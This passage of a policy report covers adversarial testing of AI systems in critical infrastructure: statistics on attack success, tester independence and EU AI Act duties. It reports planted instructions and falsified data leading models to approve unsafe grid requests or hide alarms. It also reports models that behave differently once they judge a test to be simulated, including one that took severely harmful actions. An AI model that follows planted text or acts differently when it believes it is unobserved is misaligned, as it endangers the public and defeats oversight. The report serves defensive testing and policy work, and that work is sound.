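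A published figure means little unless the report also states what the testers counted, because these measures can give very different impressions. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 26% of the time (1 − 0.98^15). Opus 5's score of 2.0% would therefore be much worse if it referred to single attempts. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% per user session, but dividing all successes by all attempts gives about 3.4%.

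The test also needs a way to decide whether an attack worked. In the 2025 competition, AI systems judged the attempts first, and experts from the British and American AI safety institutes handled appeals. Lee and colleagues didn't need judges because they determined the result from the state of the simulated plant. The utility can do the same with chlorine levels and alarm displays if it has defined its harms in those terms.

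Measuring utility under attack helps identify assistants that pass by ignoring the material they are supposed to use. An assistant that ignored every maintenance note would resist every instruction planted in one, but it would be much less useful to staff.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers choose 300 attacks at random from a large collection, and none works. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

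(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

This is the 95% upper bound. For any reasonably large number of clean trials, 3 divided by that number is a good approximation.

Even with a bound of 1%, an attacker who can try many times may well succeed. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that 300 trials will find nothing (0.999^300), but an attacker who can try 2,000 times has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^2000). The testers would need around 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.1%. The utility can also limit the number of tries. If its security staff notice and block an attacker after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance drops to 2%.

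Both calculations assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, but real attackers learn from their failures. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word a planted note and ten of them always work. An attacker who picks wordings at random succeeds 0.1% of the time, as before. But an attacker who sees that one wording nearly worked can try similar ones, and once they find one that works, they can use it every time. The 1% bound also applies only to attacks drawn from the testers' collection, and attackers can use others.

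*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) illustrates the problem with an experiment in which three Claude 5.5 models decided whether solar plants in a simulated power grid could safely export more power. An attacker falsified the plants' data to make unsafe requests look safe. The models often checked the data against independent meters, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests pushed the voltage over its limit. Xia gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the rate of such failures, using a slightly stricter version of the formula above.

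That bound is probably too low, because the 174 requests came from only 29 situations, each tested on three models with two versions of the attack. If the 29 situations were the only independent trials, the bound would be about 10%. The zero also depended on the attack used. When the attacker added a note saying that checks were unnecessary, two of the three models approved unsafe requests, three out of 87 in total.

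Lee and colleagues' results support this. In a separate part of their study, the attacking AI wrote new messages against each model and adjusted them as it went. It succeeded in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 11.4% for the recorded attacks, and in 37.5% of sessions against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 8.7%. The two sets of sessions also differed in other respects, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. But the order of the two models reversed, so a utility choosing between them based on recorded attacks could have picked the one more vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

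Adaptation also mattered in other research. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks got past defences against which attacks had a reported success rate of zero. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried to extract harmful content from those two models and found that simple disguises had almost stopped working. Most of the attacks that still succeeded adjusted themselves over repeated attempts.

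The utility needs both kinds of test. A fixed set of attacks gives a success rate that the utility can compare from month to month. Skilled testers who are free to improvise show how badly the system can fail, and their report should state how long they took to find a way in.

### Faults outside the model

Xia's experiment also tested a common safeguard for AI in power systems, a program that simulates each proposed action and blocks it if the result looks unsafe. The program used the same data as the AI, so false data could cause both to make the same mistake. When the attacker falsified that data, the program approved 95% of unsafe requests. A test of the language model alone could not have found this flaw.

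The water utility could have the same weakness. If the assistant and the chlorine alarm rely on one sensor, a false reading from that sensor makes both fail. The testers therefore have to attack the whole system of sensors, software and staff. Kennedy and colleagues warn that companies building on someone else's model may skip such tests because they trust the model is already safe.

### Repair and retest

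Suppose the testers show that a planted note can make the assistant leave out a chlorine alarm. The utility could display all serious alarms on a separate screen that the assistant cannot alter. The testers would then repeat the attack many times, look for ways around the fix, and check that the assistant still does its normal work.

Xia's attempt to fix the faulty safeguard shows why it is worth looking for ways around a repair. The new version checked each request against separate meters at customers' premises, and unsafe approvals fell from 95% to 3.1%. Xia then let the attacker redesign the false data with the new safeguard in mind. On fresh cases, unsafe approvals rose to 87%, exposing a weakness that the first retest had missed. After Xia found and closed the gap, redesigned attacks still got 20% of unsafe requests approved. Xia deliberately used only requests close to the voltage limit,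 so these rates would not apply to everyday operation.

A safeguard that protects one model can also fail with another. In the nuclear simulation, the researchers could switch on ten protective rules and an AI safety adviser. With all ten rules active during normal operation, adding the adviser cut the attack success rate on GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in every role, adding the adviser raised the rate from 33.3% to 43.1%, because the adviser often approved requests from attackers who posed as authority figures. Lee and colleagues caution that the most extreme results come from a single configuration and need repeating.

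When a supplier updates the model inside a product, the new model may resist attacks that worked on the old one but fail against others, even if its overall score is the same. In the nuclear simulation, 50 of the 149 recorded sessions defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four. The utility should run its fixed set of attacks after every model change and bring back human testers after major ones, so it needs to know when the model changes. CISA advises operators to negotiate contracts in which suppliers give details of the AI in their products, and to ask for notice if a supplier discovers that its AI can give improper advice. Operators should also be able to switch AI features off.

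### When a model recognises the test

A test predicts a model's behaviour in service only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Models now often write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial. Such a model might behave better than it would in service if its reasoning treats the situation as monitored, or more recklessly if its reasoning treats the consequences as unreal.

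Anthropic's September assessment has the most detailed evidence. The company rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their rate in a real system may therefore be lower, but Anthropic could not tell by how much.

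What a model writes about its surroundings isn't a reliable guide to what it believes about them. During the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the setting was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

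The water utility can make its test bed more convincing by replaying real alarms from past incidents, with personal and sensitive details removed. It can also run the same attack in a crude simulation and in a realistic one. If the assistant hides the alarm in one and reports it in the other, the testers know the setting affects the result. The separate alarm screen also helps, because it works whether or not the assistant has recognised the test.

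## Who does the testing and what makes them independent

The invented water utility could use its own security staff, hire a consultancy or accept a team that its supervisor sends. Their reports could differ even if they ran the same attacks, because a tester who depends on the utility has a reason to stop early or soften a finding. Independence has five parts that an outsider can check:

| Question | What can go wrong |
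|---|---|
| Who selects the tester? | The operator shops for a lenient one |
| Who pays? | The operator withholds the fee or the next contract |
| What access does the tester get? | The operator keeps its weakest system out of reach |
| Who can edit or delay the report? | The operator removes the evidence behind a finding |
| Who bears the legal risk? | The operator or a supplier sues a tester who finds too much |

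Bank testers under DORA, for example, lack full independence in selection and payment.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on selecting and paying testers comes from pollution control. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire and pay an outside firm to audit them each year. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the regulator.

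The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

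Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities. They randomly placed 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

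- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (roughly $900), whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

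Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

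The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers if there were no repeat readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers without random assignment. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

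The repeat readings would be the hardest part to copy for AI testing, because two honest teams of attackers may find different flaws in the same system, whereas a college can measure the same pollutant at the same pipe. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman (2012), in which the person paying for an inspection changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. A supervisor could plant known weaknesses in a test-bed copy of the utility's assistant and check how many the testers find. Some of the testers' pay could then depend on that score, rather than on a payment for every flaw found, which would encourage trivial findings.

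### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The borrower usually chooses and pays the agency, so an agency known for harsh ratings can lose business.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the resulting bias. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency that rated collateralised debt obligations (investments built from bundles of debt). The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

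In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings upfront. An upfront fee makes it harder for a client to withhold payment over a bad result, and an AI testing rule could require one at little cost. But the client can still choose another agency next time.

### Four ways to organise the tests

| | Supervisor tests | Supervisor assigns a tester | Operator hires an accredited tester | Outsiders test without permission |
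|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Supervisor | Supervisor, perhaps by lot | Operator | The testers themselves |
| Payment | Taxes or a levy | A levy on operators | Operator | Donors, subscribers or the testers |
| Access | Set by law | Set by law | Set by contract | What any customer gets |
| Control of the report | Supervisor | Supervisor | Operator, unless the rules forbid it | The testers |
| Legal risk | Mostly the state's | Shared under the rules | Shared under the contract | The testers', unless the law protects them |
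| Example | US bank stress tests | Gujarat's experimental system | DORA tests | Consumer Reports |

A supervisor that runs the tests itself does not depend on the operator's money, but it has to recruit people who can attack AI systems, and its team's blind spots would affect every test. The supervisor could instead assign outside testers, who bring a wider range of skills. It could draw a team at random from those that know the sector and have no recent business with the operator.

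Operators would probably prefer to hire accredited testers, because they could choose a team that already knows their equipment. But accreditation alone is weak protection. Nearly a third of audits under Gujarat's old system contained false reports, even though it had accredited auditors, limits on repeat business and penalties for cheating. DORA's official test managers make a lenient tester easier to spot.

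### Testing without asking first

Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products for the public, tries to keep sellers from knowing that it is testing their products. Hand writes in *Test AI, Against What?* that the organisation spends more than $30 million a year buying what it tests and refuses free samples and advertising. Its shoppers buy cars from ordinary dealers at retail prices. One dealer later admitted that he would have treated the customer differently if he had known the car was for Consumer Reports.

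Hand, who leads the organisation's work on digital products, wants to test financial AI in the same way. Testers would download the app, open an account, move small sums through it and see what happens when something goes wrong, without the company knowing which account is theirs. Hand objects that each existing check is "conducted by someone the system knows": banks validate their own models, vendors vouch for their own governance, the bank hires the auditor and sets the scope, and the official examiner announces the visit.

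Buying the product anonymously also makes it harder for an AI model to detect the test, because the account and the money are real. But the method works only for services open to the public, such as a banking app, a hospital's booking assistant or a power company's customer chatbot, so it can't be used to test control-room systems. It also shows how the product treats an ordinary customer rather than how well it withstands a criminal.

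Outsiders who attack a product to test it may break the law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", legal protections for good-faith testers who follow established practices. They add that the protection should not create a gap in which nobody is liable for harm.

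Infrastructure needs a narrower safe harbour than consumer software does. It could cover attacks on a power company's public chatbot from the tester's own account, but not uninvited attacks on the systems that control the grid, where a mistake could injure people. Even invited testers need the supplier's permission before they attack its servers.

### Outside evaluators at AI developers

AI developers have recently begun to bring outside testers into their offices as "embedded evaluators". Their earlier written safety policies largely lacked independent oversight, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who scored 12 developers' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Seven developers scored zero even on the involvement of internal auditors.

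The argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that outsiders usually see a model too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. It also notes that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as well as on the model.

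On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

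Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Its redaction terms were broader, allowing Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and described the missing evidence as far as it could.

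Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

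Redactions can also be harmless. In a review of an Anthropic risk report in March, METR (2026) listed five redactions, assessed the reason given for each, and concluded that none of the removed passages would have significantly improved public understanding. Readers could rely on that judgement because METR had seen the full text. The right to comment lets a tester warn readers when important evidence is missing, but readers still cannot examine it.

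Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also questions METR's independence from Anthropic. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The last objection is the hardest to answer under a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

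OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within the agreed scope. The terms for Apollo and Transluce show how much such agreements can vary:

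| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models work against their developers' intentions | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
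| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes |

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit Transluce, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI but uses computing power, equipment and workspace that OpenAI supplies. OpenAI must approve the staff involved and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

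OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of the promise. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

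Who should pay the testers remains unsettled. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) presents this work as useful experience, and it is, but it also gives Accenture a financial reason not to alarm its customers.

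### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Level 1 matches best practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it for developers of advanced AI in general. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

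The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation, much as an American board oversees the accountants who audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on their clients. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business if governments adopted the proposal.

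The levels apply to developers, but a report on a power company could use a similar scale. Testers who accept the company's diagram of its network provide less assurance than testers who check for themselves that the AI cannot reach the circuit breakers.

### Which terms suit a power company or hospital

A testing rule for infrastructure could adopt several of these terms almost unchanged. Operators would have no veto, redactions would have to fit categories set in advance, and testers could say when a redaction weakened their conclusions and list any access they were refused. The unredacted report should go to the supervisor as well as the operator's board, because a board may prefer to keep bad news quiet.

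Other terms would need to change. Anthropic removed evidence to avoid helping competitors, but a grid company with a regional monopoly has much less reason to keep commercial secrets. Its best reason to redact is that attackers could use the details. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models would be especially unsuitable because almost every AI system in a control room is internal.

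The rule on staff conversations would also let a hospital suppress some of the most useful findings. A night-shift nurse may be the only person who knows that colleagues routinely ignore an AI system's warnings, and testers could publish this only with the hospital's consent. Testers could instead report such accounts without naming the source and label them as unconfirmed.

Employee-like access would be too broad in a hospital, where testers rarely need real patient records and can usually work with invented ones. It would also be too narrow, because even employees cannot inspect a model that the hospital rents from a developer. Testers would need separate rights from the developer. Operators should be able to object to individual testers on security grounds, but the supervisor should decide whether the objection is valid. Otherwise an operator could reject anyone with a reputation for finding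 flaws.

### How many testers there are

No source counts the people qualified to attack AI systems in critical infrastructure. The known teams are small, with six METR staff at Anthropic and six from Apollo Research at OpenAI. These groups specialise in advanced models, but a water utility also needs testers who understand pumps and chlorine. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors fill such gaps with subcontractors or joint teams. They also want an accreditation programme and warn that the field has to grow quickly without lowering its standards.

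A rough calculation suggests that the rule would need few testers if it started with the most important sites. Suppose each of the 88 assets in the top tier of the American priority list had one AI system that needed a test every three years, or about 29 tests a year in total. If a team of three took four months over each test, ten teams, or 30 people, could do the work. Covering all 1,404 assets on the list would take around 470 people.

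Small teams can also find a lot. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In a similar three-week test at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new weaknesses.

Money appears to be available for the best-known evaluators, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Better terms may attract others, as in Gujarat, where more auditors volunteered for the experimental system than it could use, partly because it paid well. But having more evaluators does not guarantee good tests. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about the science of evaluation and the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy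 chief, said of METR's new access that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Testers who hold network maps and lists of unrepaired flaws also become targets for attackers. In two security incidents that METR disclosed in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A rule for power companies would still have to set security standards for the testers as well as the operators.

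## What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of an AI system that protects a water or gas network to test the system and make it resistant to attack. But the developer can do all the testing itself without an outside check, and no rule requires anyone to publish the results. These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. The Act is stricter with the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers already have to test them by attacking them.

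Suppose a water utility wants to buy an AI pressure controller that monitors the pipe network and slows the pumps or opens a relief valve when a pipe is close to bursting. In the Act's terms, the company that builds the controller is the provider and the utility is the deployer.

The Act became law in 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it with effect from 27 July 2026.

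### Which systems count as high-risk

Most of the Act's technical duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Under point 2 of Annex III, an AI system is high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Finance is not on that list, though another point makes credit scoring high-risk. That point expressly excludes AI that detects financial fraud, the typical use in the sector.

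The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, interpret "safety component" narrowly, as AI that directly protects the infrastructure against failures that would physically harm people or property. The draft's examples include an AI pressure sensor in a water network, so the utility's controller almost certainly qualifies. The draft excludes a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, because separate safety systems keep working without it. It also excludes AI that only informs staff, improves efficiency or defends against cyberattacks.

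The utility's other AI systems are harder to classify. A vendor could call the control-room assistant an information tool and the demand forecaster an efficiency tool. The July amendment partly supports that reading, since it excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation. But it covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that could hide a low-chlorine alarm seems to meet that test. According to the draft guidelines, requiring staff to approve its suggestions would not by itself remove it from the category.

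The Commission wrote the draft before the amendment became law, so the final version needs to account for the amendment. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission has promised the final version by the end of 2026.

The draft also tells developers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. That makes sense only if the backup is truly separate, unlike the safety program in Xia's solar-grid experiment. A developer could cite an untested backup to avoid the duty to test.

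Under the draft, the controller is also high-risk only if a national government has identified the organisation using it as critical under the 2022 directive on critical entities. The same product could therefore be high-risk at a city's water company and unregulated at a small utility nearby. Developers must classify a product before they sell it, but they may not know which customers are on the government's list. The Commission responds that developers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that a critical utility can demand this in its contract without revealing its status.

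A developer can also exempt a system on the Annex III list by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer must document that judgement and register the system.

### What the developer must test

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to identify its foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. For the pressure controller, the developer might require the AI to catch 99.9% of dangerous pressure rises in a simulation. The article does not set the thresholds or require independent or adversarial testing.

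The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to withstand outsiders who try to alter its use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models, misleading inputs and attacks that extract confidential information. These threats fall under three of the four kinds of attack in the NIST taxonomy. The article does not mention planted instructions, but its general wording should cover them.

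Article 15 gives developers a strong reason to do adversarial testing, because they could hardly show that a system withstands attackers without attacking it. But it leaves the method and amount of testing to them. One developer could spend two days replaying old attacks while another hires specialists for two months, and both could declare that their product complies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

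The utility does receive some of the results. Article 13, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer tested. They must also describe known circumstances that could make the system perform worse. A utility could use this information to compare products, but it would be relying on the developer's account of its own test.

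### Where outside checks and publicity disappear

Before selling the controller, the developer must complete a conformity assessment to show that the controller meets the Act's requirements. For some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the assessment must involve a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU country has authorised to do this work. *Article 43* does not require one for infrastructure AI, so the developer reviews its own quality controls and technical documents, then signs a declaration that the product complies.

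Two other articles single out infrastructure AI for lighter treatment:

| Provision | General rule for Annex III systems | Rule for infrastructure AI | Changed in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 43(2), outside assessment | None, except for some biometric systems | None | No |
| Article 49, registration | EU database, mostly public | National register | No |
| Article 27, fundamental rights assessment | Required of public bodies and some private operators | Not required | No, only the paperwork for other systems |

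The July amendment added one route to an outside assessment. If EU product-safety law, such as the rules on pressure equipment, also covers the AI system, the developer must follow that law's assessment procedure, which may involve a notified body. A controller sold as separate software would probably not qualify.

According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the EU database, developers must upload their instructions for use when they register a high-risk system. Those instructions contain the tested levels of robustness and security, so outsiders should be able to read these results for many high-risk systems outside critical infrastructure. For infrastructure AI, the Commission's text of *Article 49* requires registration only "at national level" and does not specify whether the public can see the entry.

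Secrecy makes sense for some details, because a public list of which AI protects which water network would help attackers. But the article applies the same rule to harmless details. The exception also covers only high-risk systems. If a developer decides that its infrastructure AI poses no significant risk, the wording of Article 49(2) requires the developer to register it in the EU database, so the public could learn more about that system than about a more dangerous one.

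The exemption in the European Commission's text of *Article 27* has less effect on security, because a fundamental rights assessment does not involve attacking the AI. The assessment describes who might be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. Still, without the exemption, a public water company would have to consider these questions before using the controller and send the results to an authority.

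National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, will oversee infrastructure AI. The July amendment made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, but not for infrastructure systems. The national authorities can demand documents and, under general EU product law, buy products under a cover identity and take them apart. An authority could therefore test the controller much as Consumer Reports tests a car, but no rule requires it to do so regularly.

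### How the Commission could require outside assessment

Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to infrastructure AI without proposing a new law. It would do this through a delegated act, which can change limited parts of an existing law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, could block the act within three months, or six if either asked for more time.

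Before acting, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment prevents or reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity and resources. Neither consideration currently favours quick action. Developers will not have to assess infrastructure AI until December 2027, so evidence that self-assessment fails will take time to appear. Notified bodies have little reason to hire experts in water and gas systems until someone requires their services, yet the Commission must take their lack of capacity into account.

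The July amendment created another practical obstacle by adding a list of codes that show which types of AI a notified body can assess. The list covers AI in regulated products, biometric AI and the underlying technologies, but has no category for infrastructure. The Commission can add one by a separate delegated act.

Even then, EU law would require less than the proposal. In the procedure that Article 43(6) would extend, the developer chooses the notified body. That body examines the developer's quality controls and documents, and runs its own tests if it is not satisfied with the developer's. It does not have to simulate a determined attacker or publish its findings. The procedure would catch a developer that had barely tested its controller, but a competent developer could pass without anyone having attacked the controller.

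### What the utility must do

Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 will require the utility to follow the developer's instructions and assign trained staff with enough authority to oversee the controller. The utility must monitor the controller's performance and keep its logs for at least six months. The utility must also stop using the controller and inform the developer and the authority if it has reason to think the controller is dangerous. The July amendment did not change this article.

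Article 26 does not require the utility to test anything, which is the largest difference from the proposal. The developer's test before sale cannot cover the assembled system, and a utility that follows the instructions can leave that system untested.

That changes if the utility turns an ordinary AI product into a high-risk one, for example by connecting a general-purpose chatbot to its relief valves and relying on it to prevent bursts. Under Article 25, the utility then becomes the provider and takes on the developer's duties, including testing. The amended article requires the chatbot's original provider to share technical documents and known failure modes, and to give the utility access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system, which many vendors could do by adding a sentence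 to their terms.

Article 25 also requires the developer of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. The developer of the pressure controller could use this rule to get help from the company that built the controller's model. The July amendment made breaches of these cooperation duties punishable by a fine. These rules partly solve the problem of testing a product when another company owns an essential component, but they provide access for the developer's compliance rather than for independent testing.

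Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days after a death and two days after a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The utility must inform the developer of an incident immediately. If the controller failed and left a town without water for a week, lawyers could dispute whether the disruption was irreversible, since it ended. A failure that testers cause in a simulation is not an incident, so neither the developer nor the utility would have to report it.

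### Why the duties start in December 2027

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards were late and that countries had not set up the necessary authorities and assessment arrangements in time. They concluded that keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive.

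Late standards are a problem for developers that must sign a legal declaration of compliance, but they are a weaker reason to delay adversarial testing, because testers can find a dangerous flaw without an agreed standard. DORA's tests of financial firms, for example, have no pass mark.

For some products the delay will last much longer. If a developer sells its first pressure controller in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. The exemption ends when the developer significantly changes the design, which gives it a reason to avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

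In its March opinion on the proposed amendments, the European Central Bank (2026) welcomed simpler rules but took no position on the delay. The ECB supervises large banks but does not enforce the AI Act, and its main concern was that confidentiality rules prevent it from sharing what it learns with the market surveillance authorities that do. It asked for legal permission to share this information, warning that those authorities would otherwise have to repeat its investigations. It also wanted to exclude simple statistical models for credit scoring from the high-risk category, because people can easily see how they work.

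The final regulation includes neither change. The first omission matters more for testing because, if the ECB learned of a serious flaw in a bank's credit-scoring AI, it would lack a clear right under the Act to report it to the authority responsible for that AI.

### Stricter rules for the most powerful models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

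The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have their models tested by qualified independent evaluators, whom they choose, as well as by their own staff. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator.

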